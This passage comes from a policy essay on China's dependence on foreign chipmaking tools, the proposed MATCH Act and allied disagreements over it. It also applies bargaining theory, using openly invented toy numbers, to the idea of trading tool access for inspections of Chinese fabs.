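Photoresist gets less attention than either, but China's dependence on it may last longer. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for even the older DUV methods, according to the AI Futures Project, and have barely begun research on resists for EUV. Fabs use up photoresist on every wafer, so if deliveries ended, a fab that needed Japanese photoresist would have to stop once its stocks ran out, even if its scanners and optics were Chinese.

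### Etching, deposition, coating and measurement

Chinese firms already sell many of the other tools in volume. According to China's semiconductor industry association, as reported by Tom's Hardware, domestic toolmakers accounted for 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips or packaging. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) puts the overall domestic share at about a quarter but describes the same trend.

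Naura, which makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography scanners, is the clearest success. Its revenue was 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, more than four times its revenue in all of 2020. In the last quarter of 2025 it passed Tokyo Electron and KLA to become the third-largest supplier of non-lithography tools in China. AMEC, which specialises in etching and deposition, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025. ACM Research, which makes cleaning tools, had sales of $901 million and expects up to $1.18 billion in 2026.

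From the second quarter of 2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank by about 3% a year, while the five leading Chinese firms' sales grew by 36% a year. If those rates applied to the whole market and continued, Chinese firms would overtake foreign ones around the end of 2029. Growth of 36% is hard to maintain, but Goldman Sachs, cited by TrendForce, expects Chinese spending on fab equipment to rise from $44 billion in 2026 to almost $61 billion in 2028.

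YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, has gone furthest in replacing foreign tools. American suppliers provided roughly half of its equipment before the United States restricted sales to it in 2022. Chinese suppliers now provide more than half, and in early 2026 YMTC had 13% of the world market for NAND, the type of memory used for storage. Its experience doesn't transfer easily to AI processors, because NAND makers stack memory cells in many layers, which requires excellent etching and deposition but not very advanced lithography.

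Market shares also make China look more independent than it is, because a fab needs every kind of tool. Coater/developers may be among the last that China replaces, because Tokyo Electron has a near-monopoly on them. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

### The ASML machines already in China

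China has several hundred DUV scanners, and the American Enterprise Institute considers it almost certain that they can print millions of advanced processor dies (individual chips before packaging) in 2026. These machines would keep working even if the allies never sold China another scanner. A ban on new sales could slow the growth of China's chip output but would not reduce current output, so it is a weaker threat than the word "monopoly" suggests.

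That output could still grow a good deal. Rhodium Group estimates that China can make enough dies for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027, even with very poor yields and only a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity going to AI. If half the dies worked and half the capacity went to AI, there would be enough for more than six million. But finished chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it could easily limit Huawei's production before a shortage of scanners does. South Korean and American firms control the world supply, American rules ban its sale to China, and Chinese firms have yet to prove that they can make it at scale.

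The installed machines are also poor at making large chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judges that SMIC's newest process is good enough for phone chips but will give low yields for the much larger AI chips. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If a process left, on average, one random defect in every five square centimetres (an invented figure), about 82% of chips measuring one square centimetre would have no defects, but only 30% of chips measuring six would. Repeated exposures create more defects, and EUV would make many of those exposures unnecessary. China would therefore have a use for EUV even if it had plenty of immersion scanners.

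The allies still have leverage over the machines already installed in China through parts and servicing, which the MATCH Act could cut off. Rhodium Group expects advanced tools to degrade and eventually fail without parts and servicing. Chinese fabs are preparing for this by hiring third-party engineers and buying grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

The harm from a cut-off would depend on how fast China added its own scanners compared with how fast its foreign ones failed. If it had 300 foreign scanners and lost a tenth of them each year without servicing, it would need 30 new Chinese machines a year to keep its fleet from shrinking. Under Aishengna's current plans, a cut-off in 2027 would probably shrink the fleet. One in the early 2030s might only slow its growth, although the best foreign machines would still be hard to replace.

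### What substitution could do to the American lead

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

The transactional scenario assumes President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. The American advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times if China struggles to expand its own chip production, or to 3 times if it succeeds. The other scenario assumes Washington enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia AI chip. This doubles the advantage in 2027, from 6 times to 12. By 2030 it reaches 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if it grows quickly.

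The advantage in 2030 is 5 times if the United States is generous with chips and cloud access and Chinese production disappoints, and it is the same if the United States is strict and Chinese production does well. On these estimates, success in making its own chips would help China about as much as a relaxed American policy.

If UBS and the AI Futures Project are roughly right about immersion scanners, most of China's advanced chips before 2030 will still come from ASML machines. Allied decisions about parts and servicing could therefore affect whether the American advantage under strict enforcement ends up closer to 5 times or 17 times. That would make continued servicing a valuable offer to China, but also a major concession by the United States, because it would shrink the American lead.

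### Whether controls speed up substitution

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are limiting China's access to the best technology in the short term but pushing it towards self-sufficiency. YMTC's switch to Chinese suppliers after 2022 and the history of Chinese scanners are both good evidence for this. SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, built a prototype for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 and has made no commercial sales of it since. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on such a machine in its fab. Toolmakers improve a scanner by watching it process real wafers, so they need customers who will tolerate its early faults. The controls give Chinese toolmakers those customers by cutting fabs off from better machines.

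Chinese toolmakers might have found many of their new customers without the export controls, because Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency began earlier, as Perry World House points out. Since the end of 2025, China has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms, which helps the toolmaker Naura whatever the allies do. The domestic share rose from 10% to 35% while China was subsidising its toolmakers and the allies were tightening controls, so the rise doesn't show how much each contributed.

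People who make this argument tend to leave out that the controls also set China back. People with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years. In Senate testimony, David Feith said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

A ban's effect on substitution seems to depend on whether a passable Chinese tool already exists. If it does, as in etching, a ban sends buyers to the domestic supplier and speeds up substitution. For EUV, buyers have no alternative. Seven years of denial have given China a strong reason to build its own EUV scanner, but it has not yet done so. Immersion scanners are becoming more like etching tools, and a ban on them would speed up substitution more as Aishengna's machines improve.

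The table gathers the stages and forecasts. Where it gives no firm date, the evidence on market shares is too thin to support one.

| Tool or material | Stage in late 2026 | Saleable chips | Volume production | Independence in parts and servicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | Prototype | First working chips: 2028 (official target) or 2030 (insiders, per Reuters) | 2037–2044, per AI Futures Project; UBS doubts any EUV tool before about 2036 | Later still, because of optics and photoresist |
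| Immersion DUV scanners | Validation in fabs | From 2027, if trials succeed | 2028–2031, per UBS; 2032–2038 for 7-nanometre chips, per AI Futures Project | Probably the 2030s; needs Japanese parts now |
| Etching and deposition | Volume production for memory and older chips | Reached | Reached for memory; no firm date for the most advanced processors | Partial; no firm date |
| Measurement | In commercial use, with a 25% domestic share | Reached for some steps | No firm date; behind etching | No firm date |
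| Coating and developing | Heavy dependence on Tokyo Electron | No firm date | No firm date | No firm date |
| DUV photoresist | Domestic share below 1% | Reached only on a very small scale | No firm date | No firm date |
| EUV photoresist | Early research | No firm date | No firm date | No firm date |

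## Can the allies use the monopoly together?

Chinese fabs may need foreign tools for years, but no single government controls all of them. ASML needs export licences from the Dutch government, Tokyo Electron and Nikon from the Japanese government, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the US government. To trade tools for inspections, these governments would all have to make China the same offer and keep to it. In late 2026 the United States and the Netherlands openly disagreed about how much to withhold.

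### Who licenses what

A toolmaker normally applies for a licence in the country it exports from. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools since July 2023. Germany licenses exports from its own territory, but Zeiss ships its mirrors to ASML in the Netherlands, and goods moving within the European Union rarely need an export licence. The mirrors then leave Europe inside ASML's scanners, under a Dutch licence.

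American law complicates this because it also covers some machines made abroad. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* traces how the Dutch and American rules came to overlap. In June 2023 the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for ASML's most accurate immersion scanners, which align one layer over another to within 1.5 nanometres. That October the United States claimed authority over less accurate scanners, with errors of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they contained any American content and were going to fabs that make advanced chips. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for this second group, and the American rule stopped applying to them.

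ASML would find it very hard to escape American jurisdiction. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its scanners also contain chips designed with American software.

### What ASML gave the Dutch

Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the negotiations behind these rules to see whether ASML gave the Netherlands any leverage over the United States. ASML probably gives the Dutch the strongest position in the chip supply chain that a middle-sized country could hold. If it gave them little leverage, other middle-sized countries should expect even less from their own companies.

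Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments and coded their answers, for example by whether they thought the Dutch would have acted as early without American pressure. The published account is a preview of a forthcoming paper and doesn't give the number of interviews.

Some of the events look like the result of Dutch leverage. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, and Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, publicly called this a "down payment". The United States and the Netherlands reached an unpublished deal on immersion scanners in January 2023, yet Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping the restricted models to China until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

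Most of the interview evidence is against this view. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after American officials found out how many scanners were going to China. The Americans could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one of them described it as a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued voluntary cooperation with allies. Some also worried that foreign toolmakers would respond by replacing American parts in their machines. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. The Netherlands could have hurt the United States by stopping EUV deliveries, but this would have wrecked ASML's business.

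The interviews are weak evidence about motives, because their number is unknown and former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as a matter of principle. But the conclusion fits the sequence of rules, in which the Dutch repeatedly ended up adopting what Washington wanted.

The study is about leverage over the United States, so it doesn't show how much the allies could get from China. It does suggest that Washington can usually make the Netherlands withhold tools. American pressure even helped the Dutch, since the October 2023 rule let them tell Beijing that they had no choice. That excuse would hurt them in a bargain over inspections, because a Dutch promise to keep servicing Chinese scanners isn't worth much to China if Washington can override a Dutch licence.

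The Dutch government did not fully control ASML either. The volume of the company's sales to China in 2023 surprised the government, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive. To adjust supply according to how well inspections were going, governments would need much more information about what their companies were shipping, and they would need it much sooner.

### The MATCH Act

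The MATCH Act would replace the Biden administration's restraint with a deadline. Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April, together with a Senate version. The original text would ban sales to China of all immersion scanners, regardless of accuracy, and of several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

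A broader ban would cover the fabs of Huawei, SMIC and other leading Chinese chipmakers, and the sites of Chinese toolmakers. They could not buy any tool or part subject to American law, or have one serviced. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and the administration could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If they still had not adopted them, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' tools.

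Supporters say this would close a gap. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that the Netherlands and Japan never fully matched the American rules, so Chinese chipmakers could import hundreds of older scanners. Supporters also want to end the disadvantage to American toolmakers, which have had to give up Chinese business that foreign competitors could keep.

The bill has become milder since April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that a committee amendment had dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep features at very low temperatures. In June the bill's main House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a new version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gave allies 240 days and required licences for servicing,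 but did not order officials to refuse them. Under another clause, nothing in the amendment directed the administration to impose controls that allied rules did not match in practice.

By mid-July there was a move to add the measure to the defence bill, along with two others on AI chips, and Beijing had protested, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of passing than a standalone one.

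ASML's possible losses depend on how much of its Chinese business the MATCH Act would end. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, gives the usual estimate as $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue but reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk. ASML has become less dependent on China, which supplied 29% of its sales in 2023 and should supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Even so, few governments would willingly let an ally's legislature decide whether their largest technology company keeps a fifth of its revenue.

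### Europe takes the Dutch side

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and hardened its language by the autumn. On 18 November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Eight days later, the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States should not determine export policy for Dutch companies. If the bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

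On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands against the US MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of reporting by Politico, says that several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own reason to object, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was already preparing for a possible trade confrontation.

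Congress carried on regardless, and on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act and the two chip bills in the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that his approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. The reported version gives allies 150 days, as the original did, but would let companies service restricted tools in China with American permission. As of 5 December, neither chamber had held a final vote on the package.

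Japan's position is less clear. It would face the same deadline as the Netherlands, and the restrictions would cover Tokyo Electron. But its government seems to have said little in public, and the coalition of 30 November was entirely European. The government may be content with the bill, or it may be leaving the Europeans to oppose it. Japan's position matters for immersion scanners because Nikon is the only company besides ASML that makes them. China already buys some from Nikon, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*.

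### A law that China could not satisfy

The MATCH Act would deny China chipmaking tools, and neither the April nor the June text mentions inspections. The United States could lift its controls on Dutch tools once the Netherlands adopted equivalent ones, but nothing China did would get them lifted.

It could also get in the way of a later bargain. If the Netherlands agreed to supply a Chinese fab that had admitted inspectors, American officials would probably have to treat this as a weakening of Dutch controls under the original text and reimpose their own within 60 days. The June version is a little more flexible because its presumption of denial allows exceptions. The reported change on servicing would help more, because the administration could license repairs at inspected fabs without going back to Congress.

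The law would expire after five years, at the end of 2031 if it passed in December 2026. By then, a threat to stop selling immersion scanners may have lost most of its force. A government that wanted to trade those scanners for inspections would therefore have to do so largely under this law or persuade Congress to change it.

### Threats and promises need different partners

The allies can stop a fab by withholding one essential kind of tool, if everyone who sells it takes part. To keep a fab running, they have to supply every kind of tool it cannot get elsewhere. The table shows which governments would have to cooperate in each case, given the current sellers and the reach of American rules.

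| Tool | Main foreign sellers | To withhold it | To guarantee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | The Netherlands or the United States alone | The Netherlands and the United States |
| Immersion scanners | ASML and Nikon | The Netherlands and Japan, or the United States if its rules reach both firms | The seller's government, and the United States where its rules apply |
| Coater/developers | Tokyo Electron | Japan, or the United States if its rules apply | Japan, and the United States where its rules apply |
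| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron | The United States and Japan, with less effect as Chinese tools improve | Either government for some tools, both for others |

One defecting ally weakens a threat most when it sells a good substitute for what the others withhold. If the Dutch stopped selling immersion scanners and Japan did not, Chinese fabs would turn to Nikon. Nikon might need years to replace ASML's output, but ASML would be losing customers in the meantime, and the Dutch government would come under pressure to let it resume sales. Defection would matter less for EUV, because the Netherlands and the United States can each block a sale.

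Even a government that intends to cooperate can weaken a threat by acting slowly, because the delay gives China time to stock up. A short interruption in servicing would do little harm to a fab with two years of spare parts. ASML's sales to China jumped in 2023, after the two governments had reached their deal but before the Dutch had fully enforced it. The MATCH Act could give China 240 days to stock up if the administration used the whole extension, though the bill would require officials to explain how they were preventing stockpiling.

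Promises are more fragile, because any government whose permission is necessary can break them. A group of fairly reliable governments can therefore be unreliable. Suppose a fab needs tools and parts from three countries, and each government is 80% likely to keep issuing licences for as long as the inspections last. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do so is about 51%. The 80% is invented, and real decisions would not be independent, since allies watch one another.

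The United States can partly solve the problem of threats by forcing its allies to withhold tools and repairs, but it has no comparable way to make them provide either. The foreign direct product rule can stop an ASML engineer from repairing a scanner in Shanghai, but it cannot make the Dutch government license the repair or make ASML send the engineer.

China can also try to divide the allies. IO+ reports that this year it adopted decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then have to break Chinese law to obey American law. Beijing could also offer large orders to a country that kept selling, or cut off minerals to one that stopped.

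### Whether inspections would be easier to agree on

A joint demand for inspections would remove some of what the Europeans dislike about the MATCH Act. A policy of denying tools to China loses ASML business there for as long as it lasts. If access depended on inspections instead, ASML could keep supplying fabs that admitted inspectors, and China would partly decide how much business ASML lost. In return for their restraint, European governments would also get information about Chinese chip production that they could not easily collect themselves.

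Sefcovic said the EU was ready to deepen coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". The phrase commits the EU to very little, but it suggests that the Europeans object more to American orders than to the controls themselves. They would likewise object to an inspection demand that Congress wrote and gave them 150 days to adopt. The demand would have a better chance if the supplier countries drafted it together and each gave something up. The Dutch asked for this in 2022, when they wanted the United States to restrict its own companies too.

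The allies would find it harder to agree on when China had complied. Suppose a fab handed over most of its records but kept inspectors out of one building. The Netherlands would lose sales by calling this a violation, so it would be tempted to accept the fab's explanation. American officials who wanted to preserve the lead in AI would be tempted to reject it. This disagreement doesn't come up when the allies simply deny China the tools.

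If the suppliers promised in advance to base their licences on the findings of neutral inspectors, those inspectors could decide whether the fab had complied. Congress would then have to let an international body's report determine whether a Dutch engineer could repair a scanner at SMIC, and many of its members have spent 2026 trying to put those repairs under American control.

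## Does a shrinking advantage help or spoil a lasting bargain?

Even if the allies agreed on an offer and let neutral inspectors judge China's compliance, everyone would know that the allies' position was weakening each year. Supporters of an early trade see this as a reason to hurry, but it also means that China could reopen or leave the agreement once its own tools worked. The allies would have to allow for that before signing. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war, and business scholars in disputes over mines and oil.

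### When the stronger side is in decline

War is costly for both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or determination, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, where at least one of them would later have good reason to break any bargain they could make now.

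A shift in power can create a commitment problem even if both sides know everything about each other. The rising state would like to promise to stay moderate once it is strong, because this would remove its rival's reason to attack now, but nobody could hold it to the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. His example is Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed German and Austrian leaders. Russia might have gained by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there anyway, and Austria would have had to put up with it.

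In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and both care a great deal about the future. In the simplest version of the model, the declining state attacks if waiting would cut its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. With a drop of only 10 points, the two can settle.

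"Fighting" in Powell's model can stand for any use of power, while it lasts, that also hurts the side using it. For the allies, that would be denial, which would lose them sales. The theory therefore gives some support to keeping the monopoly rather than trading it. If China's promise to keep admitting inspectors will be worth little once its own scanners work, the allies may do better to use their power now than to trade it for that promise.

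But bargaining seems less likely to break down over tools than over territory. In these models a war settles the dispute for good, whereas after a cut-off Chinese engineers would keep developing tools and gain new customers, so the allies have less to gain by refusing to bargain. China's dependence will also probably fade one type of tool at a time, so the shift in any one year would be smaller. A sudden breakthrough in scanners would damage a bargain more than the same progress spread over ten years.

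AI could shift power much faster than scanners do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. An agreement that only counted chips would do little to reduce that risk. If the agreement also slowed AI development on both sides, the shift in power would be smaller and the rest of the agreement would be easier to keep.

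### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 Raymond Vernon of Harvard described a less violent version of the problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company considering an investment abroad starts in a strong position. It has skills the host country lacks and could build its mine elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot move it, and the government starts to ask, "What have you done for me lately?" (Eden 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). Local firms learn the business, the profits start to look excessive, and the government raises taxes or even takes over the mine.

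In a bargain over inspections, the allies would be in the company's position and China in the host government's. Once delivered, EUV scanners would be about as hard for the allies to take back as a mine. China could then ask for fewer visits one year and fewer cameras the next without ever expelling the inspectors, and it might be hard to say when the agreement had failed.

Later evidence is better for companies than Vernon's phrase suggests. According to Eden and colleagues, many case studies found bargains that did not obsolesce, especially in high-technology manufacturing, where companies kept governments interested by continuing to bring in new investment and technology. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived by building close ties with local firms.

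Chipmaking tools are more like cars than copper, because ASML keeps developing better scanners, and a fab with working Chinese ones might still want the latest Dutch model. But new technology sustains a bargain only if the government is content to keep depending on it, and China's leaders have spent more than a decade trying to avoid that dependence.

A company can also make it expensive to break the bargain. When Chile nationalised American copper companies in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing. Kennecott still lost its Chilean operations, so its alliances reduced its losses but did not save the bargain.

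Legal protection has improved since then, at least for investors. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that investment agreements now protect companies from unwanted renegotiation, so governments must get the first contract right. Eden reports that Vernon was more doubtful in 1998, when he thought that investment treaties promised little and that states could easily breach them. Inspection treaties would be weaker still, since no court could make China readmit inspectors to a fab.

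### What happens if China can leave

A toy model with invented numbers helps separate two things the allies might get for their tools: inspections while China needs the tools, and inspections afterwards. Suppose access to the tools is worth 1 unit a year to China for the T years until it has substitutes, and China values each year at 0.9 times the year before. Four years of access are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.44 units today, and T years are worth 10 × (1 − 0.9^T). Admitting inspectors harms China by a fixed amount each year, through lost secrets and inconvenience.

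If China could never leave the agreement, it would bear that cost forever in exchange for T years of access. A yearly cost of c that never ends is worth 10c today, so the highest yearly cost China would accept is 1 − 0.9^T. This is 0.57 if China will depend on allied tools for another eight years, 0.34 for four years, and 0.19 for two. The case for acting now is strongest in this case, because the allies can get less inspection for the same tools each year.

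If China can leave freely, it will accept any yearly cost below 1, because each year of access is worth more to it than avoiding that year's inspections. It will then quit at T. The allies could get very intrusive inspections this way, but only while they could still rely on toolmakers' records.

States can leave treaties, so the second case is more realistic, and it creates a dilemma for supporters of an early trade. If inspections benefit China more than they burden it after T, China apparently had a reason to accept them anyway, and the allies' leverage seems unnecessary. If they don't, China has no obvious reason to stay in the agreement.

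### How a temporary advantage could have a lasting effect

This problem can be solved because some of the harm inspections would do to China happens only once. A fab's first full declaration would give away secrets that China could not take back by expelling the inspectors later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had a related worry. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman told him that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese (quoted in Fearon, 1998, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*).

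Suppose China loses 8 units once by joining, and the agreement then brings it a net benefit of 0.5 a year. If that benefit never ends, it is worth 5 today. That is less than the initial loss, so China would refuse to join without some further reward. But once it had joined, it could not recover the 8, and it would stay for the 0.5 a year. Access to tools could therefore persuade China to join an agreement that it would otherwise refuse and would not later want to leave.

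| Years of dependence left (T) | Value of access today | Highest yearly inspection cost if China can never leave | China's gain from joining, with a joining cost of 8 and a lasting benefit worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.70 | 0.57 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.27 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.19 | −1.10 |

China joins with four years of dependence left, when access and the lasting benefit are together worth 8.44 to it, but refuses with three years left, when they are worth 7.71. In this example the allies lose their chance more than three years before the monopoly ends, while China still badly wants the tools.

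The example works only if the cost of joining falls within a fairly narrow range, from 5 to 8.44. Below that range, China would join without the tools, and above it, four years of access would not be enough. If the agreement brought China a small loss each year instead of a benefit, China would leave as soon as it no longer needed the tools. The model shows that a shrinking advantage can produce a lasting agreement, but not that it would do so here, because nobody has measured these costs for Chinese fabs.

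### Holding out for better terms

In the model, the allies' offer is final, but in reality China could refuse it and wait for a better one. In Fearon's account of international cooperation, states first bargain over the terms and then enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce because each has more to lose from a breakdown. But they also bargain harder, because good terms would benefit them for just as long.

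In Fearon's model, each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in. In one example, each side loses five times the difference between the two deals in a year without agreement, and both discount the future by 10% a year. They have a 63% chance of settling within a year, even if they bargain as inefficiently as the model allows. But if each side loses only as much as the difference between the deals in a year without agreement, the same formula gives an average delay of five years, by which time an alliance with four years left would have no leverage.

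Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will end on a known date. But the gains from inspecting fabs would continue after China had its own scanners. By then the allies would have lost the ability to trade tools for inspections, so the approaching date puts more pressure on them than on China.

China loses more by waiting if it gets no tools in the meantime. In the toy model, joining the bargain with four years of dependence left gains China 0.44. If the allies withhold the tools until it joins, waiting a year makes sense only if China expects them to add a payment of about 0.78 to next year's offer. If they keep supplying tools during the talks, a year of stalling is worth 1 to China, more than the 0.44 from joining. The allies now sell and service some immersion scanners without asking for inspections, so in that part of the market China would gain by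 drawing out the talks.

The allies could set a date for ending supplies, but China would have to believe they would keep to it. Fearon describes how negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let several deadlines pass. The deadline in the MATCH Act would apply to the allies, not to China.

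The United States might also prefer to wait. In a memo of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." Someone who accepts Anthropic's forecast of a growing lead in computing power could reason the same way today. The United States might then hold out because its lead in AI was growing, while China held out because the allies' lead in tools was shrinking, and they would reach no agreement even if both forecasts were correct.

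### When China knows more about the date

China knows more than the allies about how soon its own tools will be ready. Outside forecasts for just one of them, the EUV scanner, differ by more than a decade. Suppose the allies think China's dependence is equally likely to last two years or eight. If they offered access alone, China would gain 2.70 by joining with eight years left, but lose 1.10 with two. The allies could make that offer and accept an even chance of refusal, or they could add a payment of slightly more than 1.10, which would secure agreement in both cases but would be unnecessary if China had eight years left.

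If China were eight years from ending the monopoly, it would want the allies to think it was two years away, so it would have a reason to advertise every prototype. Even if its claims of progress were true, it would find them hard to prove. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders underestimated Japan's forces and refused to compromise. Japan could not have convinced them just by saying it was stronger than they thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. If China opened its EUV laboratory to prove its progress, the allies would learn which parts to restrict next.

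China could instead show that it did not need the tools by going without them. In Fearon's model, the state that suffers less from having no agreement holds out longer and tends to get its way. But a long delay would use up the allies' leverage. If China had eight years of dependence left and held out for five, only three would remain, and in the toy model China would no longer gain by joining.

The allies can use the toolmakers' records to reduce their uncertainty as long as Chinese fabs still order foreign parts, which is another reason to make an offer early.

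### If the United States leaves first

The United States could also abandon the agreement, and the earlier evidence on assurances gives China reason to worry that it might. In Fearon's account, elections and unstable governments lead states to give less weight to the future, because an agreement may not survive them.

A small risk of withdrawal makes a large difference in the toy model. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the United States ends the agreement, and that China then loses both its access to tools and the lasting benefit. Joining would be worthwhile for China only if it expected to depend on the tools for about seven more years, instead of four. If the chance were 10% a year, China would refuse however long it expected to need the tools, because even permanent access plus the lasting benefit would be worth only 7.89, while the burden of joining would be 8. The exact figures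 depend on the invented numbers, but the problem is general, because China bears most of the burden at the start and gets most of the benefit later.

China could reduce this risk by joining in stages. If it gave up 2 units a year for four years and the United States withdrew after the first stage, China would lose 2 units instead of 8. After three stages, it would have only 2 units left to give up. With a 5% yearly risk of withdrawal, the lasting benefit would be worth about 3.4 units to China, so it would have a reason to complete the last stage even if it no longer needed the tools.

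Dividing a bargain into small steps does not always prevent a breakdown. Powell discusses a model in which two states bargain over land that also gives military strength. They can trade it without fighting if each piece changes the balance of power only slightly, but bargaining can fail over something like a mountain pass, which gives its new owner a large advantage at once. An audit of China's first all-Chinese EUV production line could pose the same problem, since a single visit might reveal most of what China wanted to protect.

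### What could make China want to stay

This argument relies mostly on the lasting benefit, which would most obviously come from reciprocal inspection, as in Plan A. The value of inspection to China depends on what its inspectors could see. American companies get most of their advanced AI chips from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so access to fabs in the United States would leave out much of the supply. Inspections in Taiwan would be politically difficult for everyone because Beijing claims the island as its own territory. Reciprocal access to data centres might be easier to arrange, and China would learn more from it about how the chips were being used.

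Mutual restraint could be worth more to China than information. If inspections supported a limit on dangerous AI development, China would have to weigh the advantages of leaving against the end of American restraint. This would not be enough if China could cheat for a long time without losing that restraint. Fearon's model gives the longest delay in detecting and answering a violation that an agreement can survive:

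L = (1/r) × ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here z is the yearly value of keeping to the agreement, a is the yearly gain from cheating unnoticed, c is the yearly loss after cooperation collapses, and r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. The formula assumes that one discovered violation ends cooperation permanently.

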